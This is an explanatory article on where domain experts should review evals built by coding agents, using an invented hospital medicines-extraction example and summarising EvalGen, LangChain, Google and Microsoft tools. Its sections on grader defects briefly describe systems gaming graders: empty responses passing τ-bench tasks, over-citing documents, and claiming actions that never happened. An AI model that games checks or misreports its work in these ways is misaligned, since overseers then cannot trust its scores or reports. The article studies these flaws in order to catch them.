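# Human review of evals built by coding agents: where experts should take part and what the review interface should ask of them

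## What a coding agent produces when it builds an eval, and where a person can take part

An eval, short for evaluation, is a repeatable test of an AI system. It consists of cases, an environment in which the system runs, and a grader. Each case is an instruction with any files the work needs, and the grader is code or a model that turns each output into a score. Developers use evals to compare models, find faults before users do, and check that a change has not broken anything. A coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files and runs commands in a loop until a task is done. Such agents can now write a whole eval, from the cases to the report on the results.

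A domain expert, someone who can tell good work from bad in the subject of the test, still has to make sure that the eval measures the right thing, because skill with code is not enough to judge that. Experts are busy, and many do not read code. Builders of eval tools disagree about where in the process an expert's time is most useful.

### Evals of one product

The best-known evals are general benchmarks. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, distinguish these from product evals. A benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, measures a language model's general ability, while a product eval measures whether one product works on its own task with its own data.

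The difference affects who can review the result. Any qualified chemist can check the answer to a chemistry question in a benchmark, but what a product ought to do depends on the people who run it and use it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that the people closest to the users and the product requirements define success. It also recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, few enough for one expert to read in full.

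In this invented example, a hospital has an assistant that reads transcripts of consultations and extracts each patient's medicines and doses. A pharmacist there wants to know whether staff can copy these lists into patients' records, and asks a coding agent for an eval. The agent returns forty cases, a grader and a report with a score of 92%.

### The parts of a case, and what happens in a run

Harbor is a framework for running AI agents in containers, which are isolated computing environments with their own files and software. It comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion of more than 80 other benchmarks to Harbor's format. Each case, which Harbor calls a task, is a folder. Harbor's *Task Structure* lists the folder's contents, and the right-hand column below fills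 them in for the pharmacist.

| File or folder | What it holds | In the pharmacist's eval |
|---|---|---|
| instruction.md | The request to the system under test | "Read the transcript and write the patient's medicines, with dose and frequency, to medicines.json" |
| task.toml | Settings such as time limits, memory and internet access | Two minutes, no internet |
| environment/ | The recipe for the container and its files | The transcript and the software that the assistant needs |
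| solution/solve.sh (optional) | A script that produces a reference answer | Ramipril 10 mg once daily; metformin 1 g twice daily |
| tests/test.sh | The grader, or a script that starts it | A comparison of medicines.json with the expected list |

A run begins when Harbor starts the container. The system under test, here the hospital's assistant, receives the instruction and works until it stops. The full record of its messages, tool calls and their results is called a trace. Harbor then copies the tests folder into the container and runs test.sh, which must write a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Harbor aggregates these numbers across the eval, as the diagram in its *Overview* shows.

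A grader can examine the trace, the final state of the environment, or both. The two may not match. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists. Some graders are ordinary code, which can compare drug names and numbers. For a looser requirement, such as whether the list preserves the sense of "only if the pain gets bad", the coding agent would probably write instructions for an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader.

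The reference answer provides an easy check on all this. Harbor can run solve.sh in place of a real system, and if the grader fails the reference answer, something is broken. A pass is weaker evidence that the task is sound. Shi and colleagues cite a task from Spider2, a benchmark of database queries, whose reference answer used a faulty distance formula, so the grader penalised models for getting the formula right. Running the reference answer would not reveal this fault, because the grader would be comparing the wrong answer with itself.

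### Four ways a finished eval can be wrong

An eval can therefore run without an error message and still give a worthless score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting an eval. A system should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report success if and only if the system succeeded (outcome validity). They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws of each type in seven. For a product eval, it helps to divide the possible defects into four types.

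The eval may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the coding agent has written every case to ask for all the medicines mentioned in the consultation, but the pharmacist needs only those the patient should take afterwards, without the one the doctor has just stopped. An assistant that is good at spotting drug names would score well even if it put a discontinued drug in the record. Invented transcripts can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice, if the doctors in them always dictate complete doses and no patient misremembers a name. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) tried having a language model propose tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long computer tasks, but the proposals had unrealistic input files and strung unrelated operations together, so the team kept the method only as a source of ideas.

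A case may also be ambiguous or unsolvable. In one of the forty transcripts the patient takes "the little white one at night", and nothing else identifies the tablet. The reference answer is amlodipine 5 mg because the coding agent meant the tablet to be amlodipine when it wrote the dialogue. Anthropic proposes checking for ambiguity by asking whether two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on an output. Its guide also describes a subtler case at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Several METR tasks asked models to reach a stated score, but the graders required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Other cases are unsolvable for mechanical reasons. In four tasks that Shi and colleagues reviewed, the simulation never produced the events that the grader was waiting for, so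 every attempt timed out. When a strong model fails a case on every one of many attempts, the case is more often broken than hard.

A grader can also reject right answers. The pharmacist's grader accepts "1 g" but fails "1000 mg", and it accepts "paracetamol" but fails "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. Such errors can greatly distort a result. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the setup around the model was made less restrictive, though the guide does not separate the effects of the two changes.

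The opposite defect is a grader that accepts wrong answers or rewards shortcuts. If the script only searches the output for "warfarin" and "3 mg", then "stop warfarin 3 mg" passes. Zhu and colleagues warn that this kind of text matching can miss negation, and that systems can pass by listing every possible answer. They also found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, which was more than an agent built on GPT-4o passed. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, to test whether an agent would recognise and refuse them, but the grader treated doing nothing as a refusal. The pharmacist's eval would have the same flaw if many of its consultations ended without a prescription, because an assistant that always returned an empty list would pass all of those.

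Fixing one grader defect can create the other. A comparison loosened to accept "1000 mg" may also accept a wrong frequency. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore audits its graders for both defects. It searches for ways to get credit without doing the work. For example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the waypoints, so a driving route passes. It separately searches for acceptable solutions that lose marks over harmless differences in format.

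*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written graders, gives three reasons why a capable coding agent would make such mistakes. First, the agent sees the task and its environment while writing the grader, but the grader will see only the evidence that an attempt leaves behind. Second, many requirements come from the practice of a field and are not stated in the task. Third, a coding agent normally checks its work by running tests, but a new grader has no attempts to run on yet. The second reason is the one that calls for an expert. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A grader that compares only the drug and the number of milligrams would pass a daily prescription, and nothing in the instruction would lead the agent to check the frequency. In the *Veritas* experiments, though, the graders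 that agents managed to deliver erred mainly in the other direction, by rejecting correct solutions.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. It sorts the problems into overly strict tests, tests that check too little, instructions that omit requirements and instructions that mislead. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidate tasks as broken, but that figure overstates the general rate because tasks that no model can solve are more likely to be broken. Both figures describe benchmarks that take many of their tasks from existing code and data, so a coding agent writing product evals from scratch could do better or worse. None of OpenAI's categories covers an eval that measures the wrong thing, which is hard to notice when reviewing one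 task at a time.

### Where a person can act

Reviewing an eval differs from reviewing the outputs of the system under test. When the pharmacist marks one list of medicines wrong, she judges the assistant on one transcript. When she reviews the eval, she asks whether its verdicts would be right for lists that nobody has produced yet. A defect in the eval distorts the score of every version the hospital goes on to test, while a mistake in judging one list affects only that list. The two kinds of review overlap when she judges some lists herself and compares her verdicts with the grader's, because she is then using the outputs to review the grader.

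She could step in at any of seven points.

| Point | What the person settles | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which decision depends on the score, and which errors matter most | The product, its users and the harm that each error does |
| Criteria | What an output must contain or avoid | The subject and the conventions of the workplace |
| Cases | Whether the inputs are realistic, varied and solvable | Real inputs, including the rare and awkward ones |
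| Reference answers | Whether the answer is right, and which other answers are equally good | The subject, well enough to do the task unaided |
| Grader | Whether its verdicts follow from the criteria | Code or prompt-writing to inspect it; the subject to judge its verdicts |
| Trial runs | Whether a failure lies with the system, the case or the grader | How to read a trace, and the subject |
| Reading of scores | Whether the result supports the decision | The purpose, and some statistics |

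The pharmacist can settle the first four without opening a code file. The grader is harder for her to check. She probably cannot tell from the script that it will mark "1000 mg" wrong, but she will see the mistake at once if shown the rejected answer. Many such mistakes surface in trial runs. In *Towards Automating Eval Engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reports that the first grader was rarely the final one at LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. Trivedy recommends reading the system's trace alongside the grader's evidence and reasoning.

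Scores also need interpretation, because an AI system can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic's guide shows that a system that passes a case 75% of the time will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A medicines list has to be right at every consultation, so the lower number is closer to what the pharmacist wants to know.

Review matters more at the early points than at the late ones, because an error about the purpose spoils all forty cases, while a wrong reference answer spoils one. But an expert may find it hard to state the purpose and criteria well until they have seen what the assistant gets wrong, which is a reason to show them some outputs earlier.

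### In, on and outside the loop

Software developers have terms for how closely a person supervises an agent. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes two cycles of work. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, look at the result and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces intermediate products such as code and tests. A person in the loop inspects what the agent makes, line by line if need be. A person outside the loop says what the outcome should be and leaves the how loop to the agent. Morris favours a position between these, on the loop, where the person maintains the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer the agent.

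The positions differ most clearly in how people respond to a fault. Suppose the grader wrongly fails "1000 mg". If the pharmacist is in the loop, she learns of this and has that grader corrected. If she is on the loop, she responds by adding a standing rule that every grader must convert units and accept both names of a drug, and the agent rebuilds all forty cases under it. If she is outside the loop, she reads the 92% and never learns of the fault.

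Morris objects to working in the loop because agents write code faster than anyone can inspect it, so people become a bottleneck. The same is true of evals. But the case for staying outside the loop is weaker for evals than for ordinary software, because users notice when software misbehaves, while a faulty eval just produces a plausible number. Working on the loop also has a drawback, because the pharmacist can write the rule about units only after someone has noticed a rejected answer.

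Existing tools and projects bring the expert in at one of three points. Husain and Shankar want people to look at the system's outputs before they automate anything, so that the criteria come from their judgements. In the LangChain tool that Trivedy describes, the coding agent interviews the user, proposes what to test and asks for approval of each eval as it is being developed. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), an agent builds the entire benchmark on its own, and people then audit a sample of the tasks and verdicts.

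## The expert judges outputs first, and the criteria come from the judging

In Husain and Shankar's approach, the pharmacist reads some of the assistant's lists and notes what is wrong with each before she writes any criteria. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes it as a common mistake to write a rubric (the set of criteria for grading a case) before looking at any data.

### Why read outputs before writing criteria

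Experts follow many rules that they would not think to write down. If the assistant writes "levothyroxine 50 mcg", the pharmacist marks it wrong at once, because her hospital spells out "micrograms" so that nobody reads the dose as milligrams. She might leave this rule off a list of criteria because it is so familiar to her.

She also cannot predict how the assistant will fail. In one consultation the doctor says "if five doesn't do it, we'll try ten", and the assistant records 10 mg as the current dose. Few people would foresee that error, and they might well spend time on graders for errors the assistant never makes. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, use the term error analysis for reading outputs to find out how a system fails. They consider it the most important activity in evals because it helps a team decide which evals to write.

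Husain and Shankar (2026) warn in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that if the agent suggests problems too early, its guesses can bias the expert, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. A pharmacist who starts from an agent's list of six likely faults will probably look for those six. Husain and Shankar base this warning on teaching and on work with more than 50 companies, not on controlled trials.

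A language model that reads the outputs in place of the expert can miss errors. In an interview, *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes a classroom demonstration in which she and Husain paste a faulty trace into ChatGPT and ask whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT answers that it was. A current model with a better prompt would probably find more errors, but no model can know the hospital's rule about micrograms unless someone supplies it.

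Evals can be top-down, built from criteria written in advance, or bottom-up, built from failures found in real outputs. In *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps*, Yang (2026) describes asking Husain and Shankar to audit the evals for an AI tool that helps him produce a podcast. They found good top-down evals, such as a check that every takeaway has between 240 and 330 characters, but almost no bottom-up ones. To find bottom-up failures, they advised Yang to compare the tool's drafts with the versions he published. They recommended doing this for 10 to 20 past examples before turning any failure into an eval, since a criterion drawn from one or two examples may fit only those.

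### How EvalGen turns a person's grades into graders

Much of this thinking goes back to EvalGen, a research prototype that helps a developer build graders for the outputs of a single prompt (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, *Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

In EvalGen, the user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria based on the prompt, such as a word limit. The user edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check each one. Users can also write the criteria themselves, or grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.

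GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, since some will crash and others won't check what the user meant. While EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs, the user grades outputs too. The user sees one output at a time and gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with an optional note on what is wrong. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look suspect and outputs that do not, so the user sees both good and bad ones. An output looks suspect when it fails candidates that most other outputs pass. When Shankar and colleagues tried picking outputs at random instead, the quality of the resulting graders varied widely from trial to trial.

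Once the user stops grading, EvalGen keeps one candidate grader per criterion, the one that agrees best with the user's grades. A report card shows how well each grader and the whole set agree with those grades. The user can then run the graders on every output and view the results in a table.

EvalGen measures agreement with two quantities. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the graders fail. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they also fail. In both cases the user decides what is good or bad, and an output fails if any grader in the set fails it. Alignment combines the two as a harmonic mean:

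alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

If "good" counts as the positive class, coverage is the true negative rate and 1 minus the false failure rate is the true positive rate. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two terms. A grader that fails everything has perfect coverage but a 100% false failure rate, so its alignment is zero.

One of the paper's test tasks was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded every description and judged 49 of them bad. EvalGen's graders had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39, so their alignment was 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 ÷ (0.73 + 0.61), or 66%. They caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions they failed were good.

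### EvalGen and a fully automatic tool

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that Shankar helped build. SPADE writes criteria and graders without human input, then picks the smallest set of graders that covers its criteria and stays under a limit on false failures. In the second test task, which was close to the pharmacist's, a model extracted symptoms, new medicines, doses and other details from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, leaving out anything that could identify the patient.

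SPADE had the researchers' grades for all the outputs. EvalGen had only 16 per task, because Shankar and colleagues thought it impractical to expect a user to grade many more in one session. The researchers also chose EvalGen's criteria, three for the medical task and four for the product task.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders in the final set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
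| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, the human choice of criteria helped EvalGen catch many more of the bad descriptions than SPADE, with fewer than half as many graders. To detect negative comments, SPADE had written code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the description stayed positive. On the medical task, human input let EvalGen use two fewer graders than SPADE, leaving out one that checked for a neutral tone nobody had asked for. It did not improve accuracy, and both tools missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

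The published version of the paper describes this comparison as a sanity check, and it should carry little more weight than that. The research team both set EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, which probably favoured EvalGen. The comparison tests whether people should choose the criteria at all, not whether they should look at outputs before choosing them.

### Criteria drift

The evidence about order comes from a study in which nine practitioners, all with experience building products or pipelines on language models, used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They were asked to write graders for a prompt that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Six asked EvalGen for criteria first, one wrote a criterion and then asked for more, and two started by grading outputs.

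Grading changed what the participants wanted, including those who had graded first. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change criteria drift. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria.

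Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the extracted names must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Everyone also had a criterion against hashtags, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same grader, which looked for the sign, so it suited only the second. The first could not state the criterion precisely until after seeing several outputs.

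At the end, the participants rated how well the graders matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants still being unsure of their own criteria. Some of those who had begun with suggestions regretted it, and one said that EvalGen should make everyone "look at at least 20 examples first". Both participants who had graded first found it useful, and one said it had revealed rules missing from the prompt.

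The sessions in Shankar and colleagues' study support the claim that these participants' criteria changed as they graded, but not the broader conclusion that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. The changes were also not necessarily improvements. The participant who did not want Nike extracted had discovered a real preference, while the two who relaxed the rule about proper nouns were adapting it to what the model could do. That may be reasonable for tweets, but a pharmacist who went from "every dose is right" to "most doses are right" would be lowering the standard to suit the assistant. An expert should therefore loosen a criterion only for a reason other than how often the system fails it.

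The study also contains some evidence for starting with a machine's suggestions. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

The expert should read outputs first and decide which criteria matter, but should not grade every criterion. Five participants doubted their own grades on criteria that code can check better, such as a word limit, since a reader can't tell 290 words from 310 at a glance. EvalGen made this worse because it treated a thumbs up as a pass on every criterion. If a user overlooked ten extra words, EvalGen lowered the ranking of the grader that had counted correctly. Several participants asked to grade each criterion separately. Husain and Shankar now recommend code wherever an objective rule can identify a failure.

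### Error analysis with a coding agent

By 2026, the expert was writing notes instead of giving a thumbs up or down, and a coding agent was doing much of the sorting.

The agent first helps assemble about 100 traces from different users and kinds of work. The pharmacist reads at least 30 herself and writes a free-form note on anything that looks wrong. Husain and Shankar suggest noting only the first failure in each trace at first, because it may cause later ones. If the assistant picks the wrong drug, for instance, the dose will probably be wrong too. Because two experts can disagree, as the participants did over Nike, Husain and Shankar would ideally give the job to one person with the final say, whom they call a "benevolent dictator".

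Kortix's *error analysis*, a set of instructions for coding agents, adds that notes should record observations, not explanations. For example, "Recorded the planned dose as the current one" is a useful note, whereas "Didn't understand the doctor" is only a guess about the cause.

The next step is to group the notes into types of failure and count each type. Husain and Shankar borrow the method from qualitative researchers, who call the note-taking open coding and the grouping axial coding. A language model can propose the groups, but the expert has to check them, because models tend to group notes that merely look alike. A model might put the planned dose and the abbreviation "mcg" together as "dose errors". The first is a misreading of the conversation and the second is a matter of house style, so they need different fixes and graders.

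After the first 30 traces, the agent searches the rest for more failures like those in the notes, and the pharmacist accepts or rejects each suggestion. She continues until further traces reveal no new failure types and don't change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar still suggest a pool of roughly 100 traces, but they no longer expect the expert to read all of them in sequence.

Not every type of failure needs a grader. If the prompt never told the assistant to spell out "micrograms", the quickest fix is to add the instruction. Kortix recommends making such fixes first and building graders mainly for failures that persist and that the team will keep working on. A grader may still be worth having after a fix if the requirement concerns safety.

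Husain and Shankar have packaged this procedure as a skill, a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. In ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026), the agent studies the data, builds a small review application and selects a varied sample. A person then reviews the sample while the agent updates the list of failure types, rechecks earlier records for each new type and chooses what to show next.

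Suppose the pharmacist first notices the planned-dose error in the twelfth list. The agent adds it to the list of failures and searches the first eleven records for the same mistake. It finds a possible case in the fourth, where the doctor talked about reducing a steroid, and the pharmacist confirms it. The agent then brings forward other consultations in which a doctor discusses a future dose change.

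The newer skill handles criteria drift better than EvalGen did. EvalGen's users could not add a criterion halfway through and had to finish the whole process and start again. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. With the newer skill, a person can change a criterion and have the agent find the earlier records it affects.

The skill has its own drawbacks. A growing list of failure types may steer what the expert looks for, even if the agent only organises her notes and does not suggest faults. The counts also do not show how often each failure happens, because the agent chooses examples that it expects to be informative. If it picks ten consultations about future doses, the planned-dose error will look more common than it is. The pharmacist would also need a random sample to estimate the true rate.

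### Evidence beyond nine developers

The study had only nine participants, who had answered a call on Twitter for anyone interested in validating graders. All of them could code, so they may not resemble pharmacists. Some later studies had more participants or more varied ones.

In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues watched twelve practitioners use a chat tool to score records such as job applications, essays and descriptions of injured patients. These participants also discovered their criteria as they went along, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

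The researchers then built Attune, which automates the first reading. A language model compares pairs of records, picks the one that should score higher and gives its reasons. Attune turns the reasons into criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Eight people with expertise in healthcare, law, education or AI evaluation tried it, and most were satisfied with the criteria it found. Five added one or two criteria of their own, and five deleted one to three. For example, an emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. After this first check, the participants rarely went back to the criteria.

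Attune's results support drawing criteria from the data, but they cast some doubt on whether the expert has to read the data first. That doubt is limited because the study did not measure which criteria were missing. Some participants added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete, when it showed only that the records lacked that one feature. Participants may have left the criteria alone because the criteria were right, or because they themselves had stopped questioning them.

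Experts' judgements can also shift when no new type of failure has prompted them to. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Participants did not know that one idea would appear in both rounds. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement). The average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. The weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

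The Duke team also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Rating a research idea out of ten is much more subjective than checking a dose, so the pharmacist is probably more consistent. But if she changes her mind about a list, the reason may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a better criterion. She could check by re-marking a few lists some weeks later without looking at her first marks.

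People can also judge outputs by the wrong things. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a study in which people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Sometimes they agreed on a score but explained it differently. Criteria drawn from quick impressions could therefore reward lists for looking tidy. This is a good reason to have the pharmacist write notes and check each list against the transcript.

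### Outputs that change, and failures that have not happened yet

Criteria drawn from one model's outputs may not suit the next model. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that any change to the prompt or the model can cause criteria drift. Suppose the hospital switches to a model that never confuses planned and current doses but sometimes merges two medicines into one entry. If the graders check only for the old mistakes, the score will go up and nobody will notice the new mistake. Kortix therefore recommends repeating the error analysis after every significant change, including a switch of model. New criteria make scores hard to compare over time, but the hospital can keep the old model's outputs and run the new graders on them too.

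The expert also needs outputs to judge. If the product has no users yet, Husain and Shankar suggest generating synthetic inputs and running the system on them. Invented consultations may be too tidy, though, so the pharmacist would see few of the mistakes that real speech causes. If staff have been correcting draft lists by hand, those corrections may be a better source because they already show what an expert would change, much as Yang's final edits did.

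Even with plenty of real outputs, an expert who reads only a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the assistant records weekly methotrexate as daily in one consultation out of 200. A random sample of 100 consultations has a 61% chance of containing no such error (0.995¹⁰⁰). Kortix suggests stopping after about 100 traces if the last 20 have revealed no new type of failure. But a failure that occurs in one trace out of 20 has a 36% chance of being absent from any given 20 (0.95²⁰). Deliberately varying the sample improves the odds if someone knows what to vary. Chopra and colleagues point out that Attune has the same limitation, because it can find only criteria that appear in the records.

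Their experiments also suggest how much written standards can add. On 86 simulated casualties, Attune's scores matched the clinicians' exactly in 60% of cases when it worked from the records alone, and in 86% when the researchers added rules from the dataset's written guidelines. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the clinicians probably followed similar guidelines when scoring. But hospitals have written standards too, and their staff should not have to rediscover them by reading outputs. The pharmacist, for example, can write down the rule about weekly methotrexate before she reads any lists.

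## The agent proposes and the expert approves each step

The pharmacist can easily write down the rule about weekly methotrexate once she thinks of it, but an empty page does little to remind her of it. Some toolmakers therefore have the coding agent write a proposal for the expert to correct. The agent would show the pharmacist a plan, then a draft case, and wait for her approval of each before continuing.

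### Why start from a draft

Levert (2026), in *Generating Evals with WIQD*, says many AI agents ship without evals because writing them from scratch is hard, rather than because of laziness. Writing forty consultations from scratch might take the pharmacist a week, but she can see in seconds that a draft gives the wrong dose. Levert presents this as an observation rather than a measured result.

Early corrections should also take less work than late ones. An AI research team at Infobip, a cloud communications company, puts most of its human effort into the first stages of work with a coding agent. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) explains that flawed research can lead to a flawed plan and then to flawed code, and that correcting generated code can leave it bloated and fragile. The same reasoning applies to an eval. In a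 proposal, the pharmacist can change "all medicines mentioned" to "medicines the patient should take from now on" in a moment. Once the agent has built the eval, it could rewrite all forty cases in minutes, but she would have to review them again.

A proposal can also be written in a form that the pharmacist understands. In *How We Build Agent Environments & Tasks*, Trivedy and Hollon describe how LangChain separates deciding what a case should look like from building it. People review a specification in ordinary language, which is much easier to read than the code and data of the finished case. The pharmacist can therefore correct a grader's specification before the grader is built, although she could not correct the grader's code afterwards.

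### LangChain's skill, step by step

LangChain released its Eval Engineering Skill in July 2026. A coding agent using the skill first reads the code of the system under test to find its prompts, tools, and the data and services behind those tools. If traces are available, the agent also studies what each tool receives and returns so it can imitate the tools in an isolated environment. It then proposes abilities to test. Trivedy suggests an opening prompt in which the user asks the agent to recommend one of these abilities and wait for the user to choose.

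The agent might propose testing whether the hospital's assistant reads doses correctly, leaves out discontinued medicines and spells out units. If the pharmacist picks discontinued medicines, the agent then interviews her about the set-up, including which tools to run live and which to simulate. Trivedy suggests simulating any call that costs money or writes to a production system, which here would include any call that writes to a patient's record.

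Next, the agent drafts two documents. One specifies a single case, and the other collects facts that apply to every case, such as the hospital's rule about micrograms. LangChain's *Eval Engineering* (2026), which sets out the skill's instructions, requires the agent to show both documents to the user and refine them until the user approves. The agent then builds the case, checks the environment and the grader, and runs the real system.

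After the run, reading the system's trace alongside the grader's can expose shortcuts. LangChain tried the skill on an assistant that answers questions about its documentation. The grader checked each answer against a reference answer and the documents cited. A system could try to satisfy this grader by citing far more documents than it needed. Other shortcuts include claiming to have taken an action that never happened and finding the answer somewhere in the environment.

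The instructions tell the agent to fix only failures that are not the fault of the system under test. If the grader rejects "1000 mg", the agent should repair the grader. If the assistant lists a discontinued drug, the agent should leave the failure alone, because the eval exists to detect it. The instructions require no further approval, so the agent can decide by itself whether the eval or the assistant was wrong. That is risky when the decision requires subject knowledge. For example, if a doctor says "hold the ramipril for now", the pharmacist should decide whether ramipril belongs on the list.

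Trivedy and Hollon recommend going through the whole process with the agent for only the first two or three cases. They suggest starting a new conversation for the second, to check whether the shared document contains what the agent needs. The agent can then draft, say, ten specifications at a time for review and build them with less supervision. At LangChain, people still had to judge whether a specification was realistic and correct the agent's tendency to write cases that were too easy. Running cases on stronger and weaker models helps people judge difficulty, but it cannot show whether a consultation resembles a real one.

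Trivedy reports that interviewing the user led to "much better eval acceptance" than generating an eval in one go, but gives no figures. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, since people may be more willing to accept an eval they helped design.

### Google's quality flywheel

Google's skill can need much less from the user. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) demonstrates it on a trip-planning assistant. The developer explains in ordinary language that if a traveller changes the dates or hotel halfway through, the final itinerary may not reflect the change. The developer also asks for a plan before anything runs.

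The coding agent reads the assistant's code and proposes two of Google's ready-made LLM judges. It adds its own criterion, which labels each revision as honoured, partly honoured, ignored or absent. It plans to simulate 25 conversations covering five kinds of revision, and to act if more than 20% are labelled ignored. The developer approves the whole plan at once.

In the first run, the assistant ignored 21% of revisions. In three of the four failures, it had stored the new value correctly but repeated the old one to the traveller. The developer then approved adding three sentences to the assistant's instructions, and the share of ignored revisions fell to 5%. This drop shows that the repair worked on that criterion, but not that the developer's approval improved the eval.

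Melnyk and Dai describe the arrangement as "It proposes; you approve," but the written instructions don't require approval at every step. Google's *Agent Platform Eval Flywheel Skill* requires the agent to print a plan before writing a script, but not to wait for a reply. Google's command-line version does require an explicit request before the agent runs a slow and expensive prompt optimiser. Anyone who wants to approve the plan itself may have to ask, as the developer in the example did.

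### Microsoft's WIQD

Microsoft's Work IQ Developer Tools (WIQD) start from an agent's manifest, the file that describes its instructions, information sources and available actions. Each element is a basis for tests. For example, an agent with a document library needs tests of retrieval and citation, and one that can write data needs a test that it asks for confirmation first.

Levert's example is an assistant that answers questions about HR policy and can open support tickets. WIQD proposes six cases and a set of default graders as a list of additions, and writes nothing to the file until the user agrees. Levert advises users to check that each case sounds like a real request, has a correct and unambiguous expected answer, uses a suitable grader, contains no real personal data and does not duplicate another. The expected answer needs the most attention from the expert because WIQD derives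 it from the assistant's instructions, not the policy documents, so it has no source for facts such as how many days of leave an employee earns.

In WIQD, the user decides what counts as good and, when a run fails, whether to fix the assistant or lower the quality threshold. In Google's example, the coding agent proposed the threshold.

| Tool | What the person does | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
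| LangChain's Eval Engineering Skill | Chooses the ability to test, says which tools run live, and corrects and approves specifications | How to build the environment and grader, and whether the eval caused a failure |
| Google's quality flywheel, as in the example | States a worry, then approves one plan and one repair | The graders, the new criterion, the scenarios and the threshold, unless the person objects to the plan |
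| Microsoft's WIQD | Reviews every proposed change, adds missing cases and sets the quality bar | The first draft of the cases, expected answers and graders |

### Evidence for early approval

The best-documented workflows with early approval come from software development and writing, not evals. At Infobip, Kapetanovic and colleagues use a workflow with four phases: research, planning, task definition and implementation. People are most involved in the first two. If implementation shows that a task was badly defined, the team redefines it instead of patching the code. They also avoid coding agents' special planning modes, which they found produce a finished plan before anyone understands the problem well enough. This is all based on the team's experience, and they acknowledge that there are no established metrics for judging whether such a workflow works better than handing the agent the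 job.

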